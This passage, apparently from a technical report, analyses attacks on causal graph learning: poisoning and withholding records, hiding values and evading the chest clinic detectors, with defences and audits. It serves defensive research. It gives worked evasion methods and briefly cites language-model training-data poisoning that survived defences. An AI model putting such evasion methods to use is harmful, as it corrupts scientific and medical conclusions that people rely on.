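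The method evaluates the algorithm on a dataset, so it does not detect later edits to the stored graph. The defender could find some of these edits by comparing the stored graph with those learned from subsets. For algorithms such as PC, disagreement between graphs is harder to interpret, because leaving out a variable can turn it into a hidden common cause, and PC assumes there are none. The check also takes a lot of computation. It took 41 learning runs per dataset here, and RCD's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

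An algorithm can pass a consistency check even if its outputs contain very little information. Faller and colleagues describe one that orders the variables by a simple statistic, draws every arrow that fits this order and adds a possible hidden common cause between every pair. Its outputs never conflict because they don't determine the size of any effect.

A related check works on a list of claims about pairs of variables. Jahn and Janzing, in *Evaluating bivariate causal statements based on mutual compatibility*, show that such a list extends to exactly one model of all the variables if the claims are linear and contain no cycles. They consider the model implausible if it needs a lot of extra hidden common causes to explain the observed correlations. Suppose an adversary changes the claimed effect of dose on pressure from 0.25 to 0 and leaves the other claims alone. The model then needs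 a hidden common cause to explain why dose and pressure still have a correlation of 0.2.

### Why a consistent forgery passes

None of these checks can detect a forgery that is consistent throughout. For the logical rules, this follows from a short argument:

*If every reported test result matches the same causal graph G, the results do not violate any of the eight rules, even if G is the wrong graph.*

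The proof uses a distribution that is faithful to G, meaning that an independence holds in it exactly when G implies it. Such a distribution always exists, and in a linear model with normally distributed noise, almost any choice of coefficients gives one. Every reported result is therefore true of this distribution. The rules hold in every distribution that is faithful to a causal graph, so the reported results cannot violate them.

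Adding more rules would not help, because any rule that rejected the forged results would also reject correct results whenever G was the true graph. The eight rules are incomplete too. Bromberg and Margaritis cite a proof that no finite list of rules covers all the constraints on independences, so some impossible combinations of results can pass.

The other checks fail for a similar reason if the adversary replaces the records with data simulated from G. Every adjustment set valid under G then gives the same estimate. With enough records, an algorithm whose assumptions hold also learns compatible graphs from different subsets. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that CICheck misses errors that fit another valid distribution. They consider such errors unlikely in normal use, but explicitly exclude adversarial use.

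### How much the adversary has to change

Forging a consistent set of test results can require many changes. Four variables form six pairs, each with four possible conditioning sets, which makes 24 tests. The drug graph implies independence in 7 of them. Deleting the arrow from salt to pressure raises this to 14, so an adversary who wants all 24 results to match the altered graph has to change 7 of them.

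If the adversary changes only the four results for salt and pressure, the list contains both salt ⊥ hormone and salt ⊥ pressure | hormone. Contraction and weak union then imply salt ⊥ hormone | pressure. This makes the altered list inconsistent, because the unaltered test found that salt and hormone are dependent given pressure.

However, PC does not run all 24 tests. If the adversary changes the result of the first test between salt and pressure to "independent", PC removes the last line connected to salt and never tests salt again. It runs only nine tests, and all nine results match a graph in which salt is unconnected to the other variables. CICheck therefore finds no contradiction, even though changing a single result has removed the arrow from salt to pressure.

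The defender can expose this change with one extra test, of salt and the hormone given pressure. Composition and weak union imply that the two should be independent, but with enough records the test shows that they are dependent. Running every possible test soon becomes impractical, since 11 variables allow 28,160 tests. The defender could instead run a random selection of the tests that PC skipped, which would take less computation, and the adversary could not predict which results to forge.

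Someone who changes only the test results leaves the original records intact. Graphs learned from subsets of the data and effects estimated with different adjustment sets come from those records, so they can still contradict the altered graph. Such contradictions can also appear if the variables are spread over several files and the adversary controls only one.

An adversary has an easier task if they alter the records themselves, for instance by shuffling the salt column. Every result then comes from the same altered data, so they don't have to work out which results need to agree.

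## Poisoned records in a medical network, and a two-stage detector

Adding a few records is easier than shuffling a column, which requires write access to the whole file. Many organisations pool data from outside contributors, so an adversary may only need an account at one clinic. Alsuwat, Alsuwat and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in the Context of Bayesian Networks*, propose a detector for records added this way. A year earlier, they had shown how few records it takes to change the graph the PC algorithm learns.

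### The chest clinic experiments

Their experiments use the chest clinic network, an invented example from 1988 that researchers often use to test learning methods. It has eight yes-or-no variables and eight arrows:

- visit to Asia → tuberculosis
- smoking → lung cancer
- smoking → bronchitis
- tuberculosis → either disease ← lung cancer
- either disease → abnormal X-ray
- either disease → breathlessness ← bronchitis

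"Either disease" is yes if the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer.

In 2018 the group simulated 10,000 records from this network and ran PC at the 5% level. PC did not recover the true graph exactly, so they started from the graph it learned and counted how many records they had to add or change to alter that graph.

| Change to the learned graph | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Join visit to Asia and either disease | 3 added |
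| Join tuberculosis and lung cancer | 8 added |
| Join bronchitis and lung cancer | 13 added |
| Join smoking and either disease | 40 added |
| Join smoking and breathlessness | 74 added |
| Separate visit to Asia and tuberculosis | 3 changed |
| Separate smoking and lung cancer | 114 changed |

They also combined two of these changes to try to produce a model in which smoking causes breathlessness but not lung cancer. They changed 114 records to remove the arrow from smoking to lung cancer and another 74 to add an arrow between smoking and breathlessness, less than 2% of the file in total. However, their account gives the new arrow in both directions, and an arrow from breathlessness to smoking would not have achieved this aim.

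The arrow from Asia to tuberculosis is easy to remove because it depends on very few patients. In the standard version of the network, 1% of patients have visited Asia. Of these, 5% have tuberculosis, compared with 1% of everyone else. A file of 10,000 records therefore contains about five visitors with tuberculosis, compared with about one if visiting Asia and having tuberculosis were independent.

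For yes-or-no data, PC can use the chi-squared test. It compares the number of records in each cell of a table with the number expected under independence, and adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all the cells. Two yes-or-no variables count as dependent at the 5% level if the total exceeds 3.84. If an adversary changes the records of two of the five visitors with tuberculosis to show healthy patients who never travelled, the total is still about 4.1. Changing a third record lowers it to about 1.1, and PC removes the arrow.

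### Why some records do more damage than others

The 74 records that created a link between smoking and breathlessness all described breathless smokers. With the other three combinations, the group needed 272 records of breathless non-smokers, 1,120 of smokers who were not breathless, or 1,701 of non-smokers who were not breathless. They conclude that to create a link, an attacker should add records to the cell that contributes most to the chi-squared total. To remove a link, the attacker should move records from that cell to the one that contributes least.

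The number of records an adversary must add also depends heavily on how common the combination already is. Suppose two independent conditions each affect 10% of patients. A file of 10,000 then has 100 patients with both conditions and 8,100 with neither. Adding 23 patients with both is enough for the test to report a dependence, because it enlarges the group of 100 by almost a quarter. An adversary who adds patients with neither condition needs about 1,965 to get the same result.

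The results for smoking and breathlessness fit this pattern. PC must condition on other variables to separate the two, so the counts within groups of patients matter. Among the roughly 5,500 patients without bronchitis, the four combinations of smoking and breathlessness rank in the same order by count as in the experiment, from about 330 breathless smokers to about 3,100 non-smokers who breathe normally.

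A defender can make these calculations before anyone attacks. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) proposes such audits for estimates of a single effect from pooled data. They measure how far contributors could move the estimate within realistic limits, not whether anyone has done so. For a graph, the equivalent would list how many records it takes to add or remove each line. If three records are enough to remove a line, its absence is too weak a basis for an important decision.

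### The two stages

The 2019 detector starts from a set of approved records and the graph that PC learns from them. New records arrive in batches from an untrusted source.

In stage one, the defender adds the batch to the approved records, runs PC again and compares the new graph with the old one. Each difference scores between 2 and 8 points, and changes that create or destroy a collider score the most. Any score above zero sends the batch to an offline check, so the size of the score doesn't affect whether an alarm occurs.

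Reversing an arrow scores 2 points even when the new graph is equivalent to the old one. This could cause false alarms, because the form of PC that the group describes picks a random direction for any line that the data leave undirected. Comparing classes of equivalent graphs would avoid the problem.

If the graph stays the same, stage two scores every record in the batch against the approved model:

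conflict = log₂ [ P(v₁) × P(v₂) × … × P(vₙ) / P(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ) ]

Here v₁ to vₙ are the values in the record. The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing them together if all the variables were independent, and the bottom is their probability under the model. A positive score means that the values are less likely to occur together under the model than if the variables were independent. The defender sends such records to the offline check, along with any that have zero probability under the model, and adds the rest to the approved set.

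The calculation takes little computation because, for a complete record, the denominator is a product of one probability per variable, each given that variable's direct causes. Most of the work is in running PC for every batch and checking the suspicious records.

### Spreading the attack over time

Alsuwat and colleagues added stage two because stage one can miss slow poisoning. In their 2019 experiments, they first attacked a file of 20,000 records all at once, using 3 to 67 poisoned records for each change. Then they kept 12,000 records as the approved set, divided the other 8,000 into four batches, and spread the same number of poisoned records across the batches.

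They report that stage one detected every attack that came all at once but none of the slow ones. The early batches of a slow attack do not change the graph, so without stage two their poisoned records enter the approved set. When the graph does change, the defender examines only the latest batch. In three of their six slow attacks, that batch contained no poisoned records. Presumably the earlier poison had left a test close to its threshold, and ordinary variation in the clean records pushed it across. The defender would then find nothing wrong with the batch and accept it.

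The detector's second stage flagged records in the slow attacks. The researchers assume that the attacker knows the data and the algorithm and can enlarge the file by at most 5%, but they did not test an attacker who chooses records that score below zero.

### How many clean records stage two flags

Stage two also flags ordinary patients. If two balanced yes-or-no variables agree in 80% of clean records, each of the two ways of agreeing has a probability of 0.4 and each way of disagreeing has a probability of 0.1. Under independence, every combination would have a probability of 0.25. Records where the variables agree score log₂(0.25/0.4) = −0.68, and those where they disagree score log₂(0.25/0.1) = 1.32. The detector therefore flags the 20% of clean records where the variables disagree, or 400 in every batch of 2,000.

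If the defender discards these records instead of checking them, the detector itself distorts the data. Starting with 12,000 approved records and adding only the 1,600 agreeing records from each of four batches raises the agreement from 80% to 87%. Estimating how much smoking raises the risk of lung cancer requires records of unusual patients, such as those who never smoked but have the disease.

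A higher threshold would help limit false alarms. If the approved model is right, at most one clean record in 2ᵗ scores above t, so a threshold of 5 would flag at most about 3% of clean records. This holds because every record that scores above t has a probability under the model of less than 1/2ᵗ times its probability under independence. The probabilities under independence add up to at most 1, so the model's probabilities for these records add up to at most 1/2ᵗ. At the detector's threshold of zero, the bound is 100%, so it doesn't limit false alarms.

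The detector also depends on an offline check that Alsuwat and colleagues left for later work. Relying on an AI system for that check would be risky. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) reports 450 runs in which three AI systems analyzed data while poisoned datasets were available to them. The poisoning succeeded fully or partly in 59% of runs. When a system avoided the poison, it was often because it had not retrieved the data, and less often because it had noticed a problem.

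### Poison made of ordinary records

A poisoned record can score below zero because stage two does not check how often each kind of record occurs. Suppose A, B and C form a chain of balanced yes-or-no variables, and neighbours agree in 80% of cases. The most typical record, with all three values "yes", has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, compared with 0.125 if the variables were independent. It scores −1.36, so the detector accepts any number of copies.

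But the copies create a false dependence between A and C given B. In a file of 10,000 records, 5,000 have B = yes:

| Among records with B = yes | C = yes | C = no |
|---|---|---|
| A = yes | 3,200 | 800 |
| A = no | 800 | 200 |

A and C are independent here, since 80% of patients have C = yes in both rows. Adding about 770 copies of the typical record raises the top left cell to 3,970 and the share with C = yes in the top row to 83%. This brings the chi-squared total to 6.0, just above the 5.99 threshold for a test with one yes-or-no conditioning variable. PC would then keep a false line between A and C.

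The 770 copies exceed the authors' limit of 5%, which allows only 500. With 500 copies, the test has about a 29% chance of reporting a dependence, compared with 5% in clean data. But the limit protects less as the file grows, because the number of copies needed rises more slowly than the number of records. In a file of about 22,100 records, the 5% limit allows enough copies.

An attacker who uses rarer records can stay far below the limit. One example in the chest clinic network is a breathless non-smoker with bronchitis, lung cancer and an abnormal X-ray, who has never been to Asia and does not have tuberculosis. Lung cancer is rare among non-smokers, but the rest of the record fits lung cancer so well that the whole record scores −5.1 under the network's standard probabilities. In a file of 10,000 records with the expected counts, adding 13 copies of this one makes bronchitis and lung cancer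 test as dependent given smoking. The 2018 experiment also needed 13 added records to link the two.

Attacks that use only genuine data also work outside graph learning. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, steer the conclusions of a Bayesian analysis by deleting some true observations and copying others. The attack can corrupt a chosen conclusion while barely affecting the rest, so a defender who spot-checks other results may see nothing unusual.

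### Watching for sudden increases

A later detector, described in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Latent Variables in Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alzahrani, Alsuwat and Alsuwat, 2024), does count how often each combination of values occurs. It adds an unmeasured variable between two variables of interest and uses it to track the four combinations of their values. For each combination, the method draws a curve showing how plausible each frequency is given the records so far. More records normally make the curve narrower and its peak higher, so the method raises an alarm when the peak falls.

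They tested it on the chest clinic network with 15 batches of 2,000 records and four kinds of attack. The peak fell twice in each experiment, and each time they rejected the batch as suspicious. They claim a low false positive rate but do not report a figure.

The alarm depends on the peak's height, which is roughly n/√(2πk) for a rare combination that has occurred k times in n records. This height falls when a new batch contains more than about twice as many occurrences of that combination as usual.

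A clean batch contains, on average, one visitor to Asia with tuberculosis. About 8% of clean batches contain three or more by chance, which is usually enough to trigger an alarm. Over 14 clean batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 69%. The peaks that Alzahrani and colleagues report imply that their two rejected batches contained four and six such patients, while no other batch had more than two.

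Those alarms came in the experiment on removing the arrow from Asia to tuberculosis. Extra visitors with tuberculosis strengthen that arrow, so an adversary who wants to remove it has to make such visitors rarer, as in the attack that changed three records, and doing so raises the peak.

The method would also miss the non-smokers with bronchitis and lung cancer. A normal batch has about 63 patients with both diseases, so four or five more would come nowhere close to doubling that number. Alzahrani and colleagues leave slow attacks and very small attacks to future work.

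### Filters and attacks designed to pass them

Security researchers met the same difficulty with classifiers, programs that sort items such as emails into categories. A common defence is to filter out training examples that look unusual. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five such filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. One removed examples far from the average of their category, and another removed those far from their nearest neighbours. The other three respectively removed examples that lay too far along the line between the two category averages, that a trained model fitted badly, and that broke the main patterns in the data.

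The older attacks they tried failed against these filters, so they designed new ones specifically to pass them. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam detector from 3% to 24%, and that of a program that judges whether film reviews are positive from 12% to 29%. One of their methods places poisoned examples close together, so that each has near neighbours and looks normal. Copying a typical patient record exploits a similar weakness, because each copy looks normal by itself.

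Koh and colleagues assume the attacker knows a lot, including the clean training data, the training procedure and the examples used to measure the error. They justify this as a cautious assumption for a defender to make. Their experiments cover simple classifiers and attacks that raise the overall error rate, so the percentages are weak evidence about causal graphs. But the experiments show that testing a filter only on attackers who ignore it can be very misleading.

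Later results mostly agree. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) is closer to the problem here because it concerns predicting numbers from other numbers. It finds that leading defences fail when the attacker keeps poisoned points close to the clean ones. With enough poison, clean points can have larger errors than poisoned ones, so a defence that removes the points with the largest errors removes clean data.

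In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training data of language models, and their attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one that had another model paraphrase every example. They recommend auditing the trained model as well. A survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), likewise concludes that most defences applied during training are still largely ineffective against poison that looks statistically normal.

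*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) provides a counterexample from text summarisation. It combines a data filter with a check on the trained model. When the researchers designed poison to evade the filter, the share it caught fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, but the model check still identified every poisoned model. The attacks contaminated 10% of the data, far more than the chest clinic attacks needed. The chest clinic detector also checks both the model and the data, but a slow attack made of ordinary records can evade both checks until the graph changes.

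### The claim that effective poisoning is detectable

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that poisoning cannot succeed without leaving detectable traces. They consider attacks that plant a trigger. For example, an attacker might add a small coloured square to some training images and label them all "airliner", so that the trained program later classifies any plane with the square as an airliner.

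Their test compares a dataset known to be clean with a suspect one. For a given image, it works as follows:

1. For each possible label, measure how well the image with that label fits the clean data, and how well it fits the suspect data.
2. For each dataset, keep the labels that fit better than a chosen share ε of its examples.
3. If the two lists have no label in common, report poisoning.

If the two datasets were independent and untampered, the probability that the lists do not overlap would be at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% for ε = 5%. Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective on an image if the suspect data leave only the attacker's label on the list and the clean data rule that label out. Any attack that meets this definition therefore produces lists that do not overlap, which is what the test checks for. The guarantee does not cover attacks that achieve their purpose in some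 other way.

The test did well on images. For small photographs at the highest poisoning rate, it missed 1.2% of images with the trigger and flagged 1.6% of clean ones. It also worked on a subtler attack, which makes tiny changes to about 1% of the training images so that the program misclassifies one particular image. It missed 9% of those cases, with 3% false alarms.

The chest clinic attacks differ in that they add records to create a false association. Esfandiari and colleagues say their definition of an attack does not cover this, although they expect their approach to detect some such cases. Their method also requires a finite list of labels, and a causal graph is not a label for an individual record.

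The approach also needs clean reference data, which slow poisoning is designed to spoil. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes its own method for cleaning poisoned data, cites tests of five defences that rely on trusted examples. All five failed when less than 1% of those examples were poisoned. These defences protect classifiers, so the figure may not apply to graphs. But 1% of the 12,000 approved chest clinic records would be 120, and none of the 2019 attacks used more than 67 records.

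### Keeping the reference data fixed

A defender can make slow poisoning harder by never adding new records to the reference data. The defender keeps new batches in a separate file and tests the approved graph's independences on that file alone.

This makes poisoned records easier to detect, because the approved records no longer dilute them. For example, suppose the attack that joins bronchitis and lung cancer is spread over four batches that arrive after 12,000 approved records. With 20,000 clean records in total, the attacker needs about 18 poisoned ones to bring the chi-squared total to 6.3 in the combined data. In the four new batches alone, the same 18 records bring the total to about 12.8, which would exceed even the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 12.0 for 20 tests, one for each unjoined pair in the network.

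The defender has to let the batches accumulate, because one batch with four or five of these records gives a total of only about 3, well within normal variation. A defender who tests after every batch also has to correct for the repeated tests.

The method is less useful against an attack that removes an arrow. A few thousand new records include so few visitors to Asia with tuberculosis that the arrow between the two may be undetectable even in clean data. If the adversary poisoned the 12,000 records before anyone approved them, keeping them unchanged preserves the poison.

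### Honest change also sets off the detector

Even a defender with clean reference data can't tell from an alarm whether someone has tampered with the new records. A clinic may start to treat older patients, or buy a scanner that finds smaller tumours. The relations between the variables then change, and the new records conflict with the approved model even though they are all accurate. If the agreement between two balanced variables falls from 80% to 70% for such a reason, stage two flags 30% of records instead of 20%. An attacker who added enough records in which the two variables disagree would produce the same increase.

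More data can change the graph even if nothing in the clinic changes. Suppose a true arrow corresponds to a partial correlation of 0.02. Fisher's Z test detects it about 59% of the time with 12,000 records and 81% of the time with 20,000. PC may therefore miss the arrow at first and find it later, and stage one will treat the correction as an attack. This could easily happen in the chest clinic experiments, where the approved graph differed from the true one before anyone had poisoned the data. Alsuwat and colleagues recognise the problem and want to distinguish attacks from real shifts in the world and from initial models based on unrepresentative data.

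The model has to accept some changes, or it would become outdated. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, note that operators of industrial control systems often retrain their attack detectors on data from normal operation to keep up with changes in the system. An adversary who can influence those data can gradually teach the detector to accept an attack.

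To tell the two apart, the defender needs information from outside the records. If a new scanner caused the shift, the shift should begin at about the time the scanner was bought. A change in the disease itself should appear at several clinics, whereas poison from one account comes from a single source. The defender can therefore repeat the failed test with each contributor left out in turn. If the false line between bronchitis and lung cancer disappears when one clinic's records are missing, someone should compare those records with the patients' original files. The comparison takes time, but it involves 18 records out of several thousand, and an adversary who controls only the data feed cannot alter the originals.

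## True records selectively withheld

Suppose every clinic signs each record on entry, and the defender rejects any record without a valid signature. The invented patients in the chest clinic attacks would then never get into the data, and nobody would need to compare records with patients' original files to catch forgeries. But whoever passes the records on could still leave some out.

Take 1,000 patients. Half of them take a drug and half have headaches, and the two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations contains 250 patients. An adversary withholds 31 patients who take the drug and have no headaches, and 31 who have headaches without taking the drug. The defender receives the other 938:

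| | Headaches | No headaches |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 250 | 219 |
| No drug | 219 | 250 |

If the two variables were independent, each cell would contain about 234.5 patients. The chi-squared statistic is therefore 4 × 15.5² / 234.5 = 4.1. This exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the PC algorithm connects the drug to headaches, even though every remaining record is genuine and has a valid signature.

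In a larger file, an adversary can create a false link by withholding a smaller share of the records. With 10,000 patients, the adversary has to withhold 98 from each of the two cells, or 2% of the total instead of 6%.

Hiding a real link requires withholding more records. Suppose the drug does cause headaches, so that 300 of the 500 patients who take it have them, compared with 200 of the 500 who don't. The manufacturer could hide this link by withholding the records of 72 patients who took the drug and had headaches and 72 who didn't take it and had none, or 14% of the records. With 10,000 patients the share rises to 18%, but it never exceeds 20%, because withholding 20% leaves equal numbers of patients with and without headaches in both groups.

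### Blanking out single values

Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues introduced a finer version of this attack in *Deception by Omission* (2023). They assume the defender can check whether the data are correct, for instance through the source's signatures, so the adversary cannot change any values. Instead, the adversary, who supplies the data, blanks out chosen values and leaves the rest of each record in place. If the defender relies on signatures, the attack works only if the source signed each value separately, because removing a value from a record signed as a whole would invalidate the signature.

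The adversary sees the complete data and knows how the defender will learn the graph. The goal is a target model, such as the true graph without one of its arrows, and the adversary tries to reach it with as few gaps as possible. For an adversary who hides values in one column, a suitable rule is

P(value stays visible) = c × P_target(value | rest of record) / P_true(value | rest of record)

where c is the largest constant that keeps every probability at or below 1.

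In the headache example, 60% of the patients on the drug have headaches, and in the target model 50% do. The ratio is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for those with headaches and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for those without, so c is 0.8. For patients on the drug, the adversary therefore leaves each "yes" visible with probability two thirds and every "no" visible. For patients not on the drug, these probabilities are swapped. On average, 200 answers remain in each of the four cells and 200 patients have a blank.

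The 2023 attack targets learners that use full-information maximum likelihood. Such a learner picks the model that makes the visible values most probable and ignores why other values are missing. A model's fit therefore depends on how well it describes the complete columns, which the adversary has not touched, and how well it predicts the visible headache answers from the rest of the record. Those answers follow the target model, so with enough data it fits best on both counts, as long as it agrees with the truth about the complete columns. Koyuncu (2024), in *Variable selection and manipulation with missing data*, likewise states that the attack can make a corrupted causal model an optimal solution in large samples.

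The exact rule can require hiding many values when the data are normally distributed. In the graph X → M → Y ← Z from the earlier sections, suppose the adversary blanks out salt values (Z) to hide the arrow from salt to blood pressure. The ratio in the rule grows without limit for extreme values unless the target gives salt a narrower spread. To keep the visible values normally distributed, the adversary has to hide at least 38% of the column.

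A learner that assumes normal distributions uses only averages, variances and correlations, so the adversary can hide fewer values. Hiding 22% of the salt values is enough to remove the correlations. The adversary hides the values for patients whose salt intake and blood pressure, after adjusting for the hormone, are most clearly both high or both low. Among the remaining patients, salt intake is uncorrelated with the other three variables. If PC runs each test on the patients with all the necessary values, it leaves salt unconnected. A test for other kinds of dependence could still detect some, but not after the attack that hides more values.

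For models of this kind, Koyuncu and colleagues also developed a shortcut that learns from a finite sample which values to hide. In the 2024 journal version of their paper, a neural network takes a record and returns a probability for each possible pattern of gaps. Koyuncu reports that the learned attacks concealed the targeted causal relations in various experiments.

### Attacks on common ways of handling gaps

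Few analysts use full-information maximum likelihood outside causal modelling. Many simply drop incomplete records, or fill each gap with the column's average or with a prediction from the other columns. Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies Using Adversarial Missingness Attacks*, extended the attack to all three methods. Their adversary runs a simulation of the analyst's work:

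1. Choose a probability of hiding each value in the column under attack.
2. Calculate approximately which model the analyst would learn from the incomplete data.
3. Measure how far that model is from the target, and add a penalty for the share of hidden values.
4. Adjust the probabilities to reduce this total, and return to step 2.

A single column of 1,000 records has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of values to hide. Working with probabilities avoids searching through them all. The longest run in the 2024 preprint of the same paper took less than half an hour on a desktop processor.

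In their first experiments, Koyuncu and colleagues tried to make an important predictive variable look irrelevant, using public data on California house prices, wine quality, German credit risks and the progression of diabetes. Alcohol content, for example, strongly predicts whether experts rate a wine highly, with a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁴³ in the complete data. After the adversary hid 15% of the alcohol values and the analyst dropped the incomplete records, the p-value rose to 0.64 on average. The adversary's target model, which ignores alcohol, classifies 72.2% of new wines correctly, compared with 72.4% for the true model, so an audit of predictive accuracy would have found almost nothing wrong.

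The attack succeeded whenever it matched the analyst's method, but hiding the same number of values at random never did. Most attacks hid between 4.5% and 18.1% of the column, although two on the house price data needed about 40%. Attacks were easier when the analyst filled gaps with averages, and hiding 5.5% of the alcohol values in the wine data was then enough. These averages are values that the analyst's own software adds to the file, and nobody measured or signed them.

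MICE, a popular program that repeatedly predicts missing values from the other columns, resisted the attacks best but still failed on the credit and diabetes data. Koyuncu and colleagues used only one filled-in version of each dataset, and note that pooling several could make the attacks less effective. Analysts gain limited protection from keeping secret how they handle missing data. Attacks designed for analysts who drop incomplete records generally also worked on those who fill gaps with averages, though attacks designed for averaging often failed on analysts who drop records.

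The attack also works on estimates of causal effects. Koyuncu and colleagues used records of 11,400 pairs of twins with low birth weights. Mortality was 16.08% among the heavier twins and 17.69% among the lighter ones, so being the heavier twin lowered mortality by 1.61 percentage points. To imitate an observational study, they kept one randomly chosen twin from each pair. The adversary then hid some values for length of pregnancy and the mother's weight gain, aiming to make it appear that being the heavier twin raised mortality by 10 points.

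The attack was repeated with an adversary who could hide values in only some of the records. The table shows the range of average estimates from four methods after the analyst filled the gaps with averages. Its middle column gives the share of values the adversary hid in the two affected data columns, among the records they controlled.

| Records under the adversary's control | Values hidden in those records | Estimated effect on mortality (points) |
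|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7% | +7.7 to +10.5 |
| 75% | 15% | +3.3 to +10.1 |
| 50% | 49% | +3.0 to +7.3 |
| 25% | 50% | −1.5 to +2.3 |

With a quarter of the records, the adversary still reversed the sign of the effect for three of the four methods. Some of this is noise, because one of the neural networks was also far from −1.61 when values were missing at random. But the two more stable methods stayed between −1.7 and −1.2 in that case, and both had the wrong sign under attack.

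### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians divide missing data into three kinds according to what the gaps depend on. Suppose some patients have no recorded answer about headaches.

- **Missing completely at random:** the gaps are unrelated to any value. A clerk spills coffee on some of the forms.
- **Missing at random:** the gaps depend only on values that the defender can see. Doctors ask older patients about headaches less often, and the file contains everyone's age.
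- **Missing not at random:** the gaps depend on values that are themselves missing. Patients with headaches are less willing to fill in the form.

The names are confusing, because data "missing at random" can have very regular gaps. Dropping incomplete records is generally safe only when data are missing completely at random, and most methods of filling gaps assume that data are missing either completely at random or at random. *MissNODAG* (Sethuraman, Nabi and Fekri, 2026) points out that such methods can give biased results when data are missing not at random, which is common in practice. The attacks above create gaps of this last kind, because the adversary looks at a value before deciding whether to hide it.

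A defender can sometimes rule out the first kind, for instance by showing that older patients have more gaps. Ruling out the third is generally impossible, as the headache data show after the attack:

| | Headaches | No headaches | Answer missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| No drug | 200 | 200 | 100 |

The clerk may have lost 200 answers by accident, in which case about half of the missing patients in each row would have headaches and the drug would have no effect. It is also possible that all 100 missing patients on the drug have headaches and none of the other 100 do, which gives the true table of 300, 200, 200 and 300. Both explanations fit the visible data exactly, so collecting more data with the same gaps would not help the defender choose between them. Here even the share of gaps is the same in both rows, which makes the loss look accidental.

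The problem also affects larger tables. The 2024 preprint cites Molenberghs and colleagues (2008) for the general result that every model with gaps of the third kind has a counterpart with gaps of the second kind that fits the data equally well. To rule out the third kind, a defender has to know something about how the gaps arose.

### Testing the incomplete file again

The learned graph passes revalidation on the same file. In the table above, the graph implies that the drug and headaches are independent, and the chi-squared total among the visible answers is 0. The false link in the first example also passes because, like any added arrow, it only removes an independence from the list of tests. If the defender tests the link itself, the chi-squared total is again 4.1, which appears to confirm the link.

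Filters for poisoned records are also poorly suited to the problem, because every visible value is correct. Koyuncu and colleagues know of no defence designed for these attacks, so they tried one designed for ordinary poisoning. It scores each record by how useful it is for predicting a clean validation set, then discards the lowest-scoring records. On the house price data, discarding 30% of the records made the hidden variable significant again, but the estimated coefficients were still six to seven times closer to the adversary's target than to the truth. On the wine data, the defence failed even after discarding half of the records.

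### Signed counts and sequence numbers

The source can make omissions visible by numbering its records consecutively and signing each record's number together with its contents. In the first example, the defender would find 62 gaps in the sequence. The source also has to sign the total number of records, because otherwise the adversary can cut off the end of the file without leaving a gap.

Numbering the records does not reveal that a single value has been removed from one. To make such a removal detectable, the source has to sign each record as a unit, including a mark for every question the patient did not answer. The defender can then tell an answer the clinic never had from one that somebody removed later.

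Using counts to detect withheld records also requires the source to number each record before anyone with a motive to withhold it has seen its contents. A doctor who learns of a patient's headache and decides not to open a record leaves no gap in the numbering. Some gaps will also be innocent, for example because a patient withdrew consent, so the defender cannot treat every gap as an attack.

A defender who knows how many records are missing can calculate the worst case, even if nobody can recover them. For the false link, 62 missing patients are enough to bring the chi-squared total down to 0, so the defender should not rely on that link. Suppose instead that the visible counts are 300, 200, 200 and 300, and another 62 patients are missing. Even if all of them belonged to the two smaller cells, the total would be 17.9, so the data would still support the link whatever the missing records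 contain.

Bian, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data*, apply the same idea to a simple type of classifier. They call a prediction certifiably robust if it stays the same however the gaps in the training data are filled. They prove that an efficient algorithm can check this without trying every way of filling the gaps, a number that grows exponentially with the number of gaps. A similar check on every test used to build a causal graph would show which of its lines depend on the missing values.

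### Completeness audits at the source

An auditor can also start from a list that the adversary does not control, such as the clinic's appointments or the laboratory's invoices, and check whether each case on it reached the defender. A random sample is enough to detect missing records. If the adversary has withheld 6.2% of the patients, as in the first example, a random sample of 47 appointments has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. In the example with 10,000 patients, where the adversary withholds 2%, the auditor needs about 150 appointments for the same chance.

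Missing records alone don't show that someone chose them for their contents, so the auditor has to recover some. This is much easier if the records are numbered, because the auditor can ask the clinic for specific numbers instead of searching through appointments. In the first example, every withheld patient either takes the drug without having headaches or has headaches without taking the drug. About half of records lost by accident would fit this description, so if the auditor recovered ten of them, all ten would fit in only about one audit in 1,024.

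The audit assumes that the list is complete and that the originals still exist. It also requires access to confidential files, which a clinic may refuse. If the clinic is the adversary, the auditor needs a list from someone else, such as an insurer.

### Learning methods that model the gaps

A defender can also learn what the gaps depend on and correct for it. A defender who knew the adversary's probability of hiding each answer could undo the headache attack completely. The adversary left visible two thirds of the "yes" answers from patients on the drug, so counting each of the remaining 200 answers 1.5 times restores the original 300.

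Gain and Shpitser (2018), in *Structure Learning Under Missing Data*, adapt graph learning to incomplete data. They distinguish between cases where the analyst knows the process behind the gaps and cases where only the visible data are available, which they describe as much harder. In simulations, their method outperformed standard algorithms in both. They also warn that treating systematically incomplete data as complete can produce a wrong graph.

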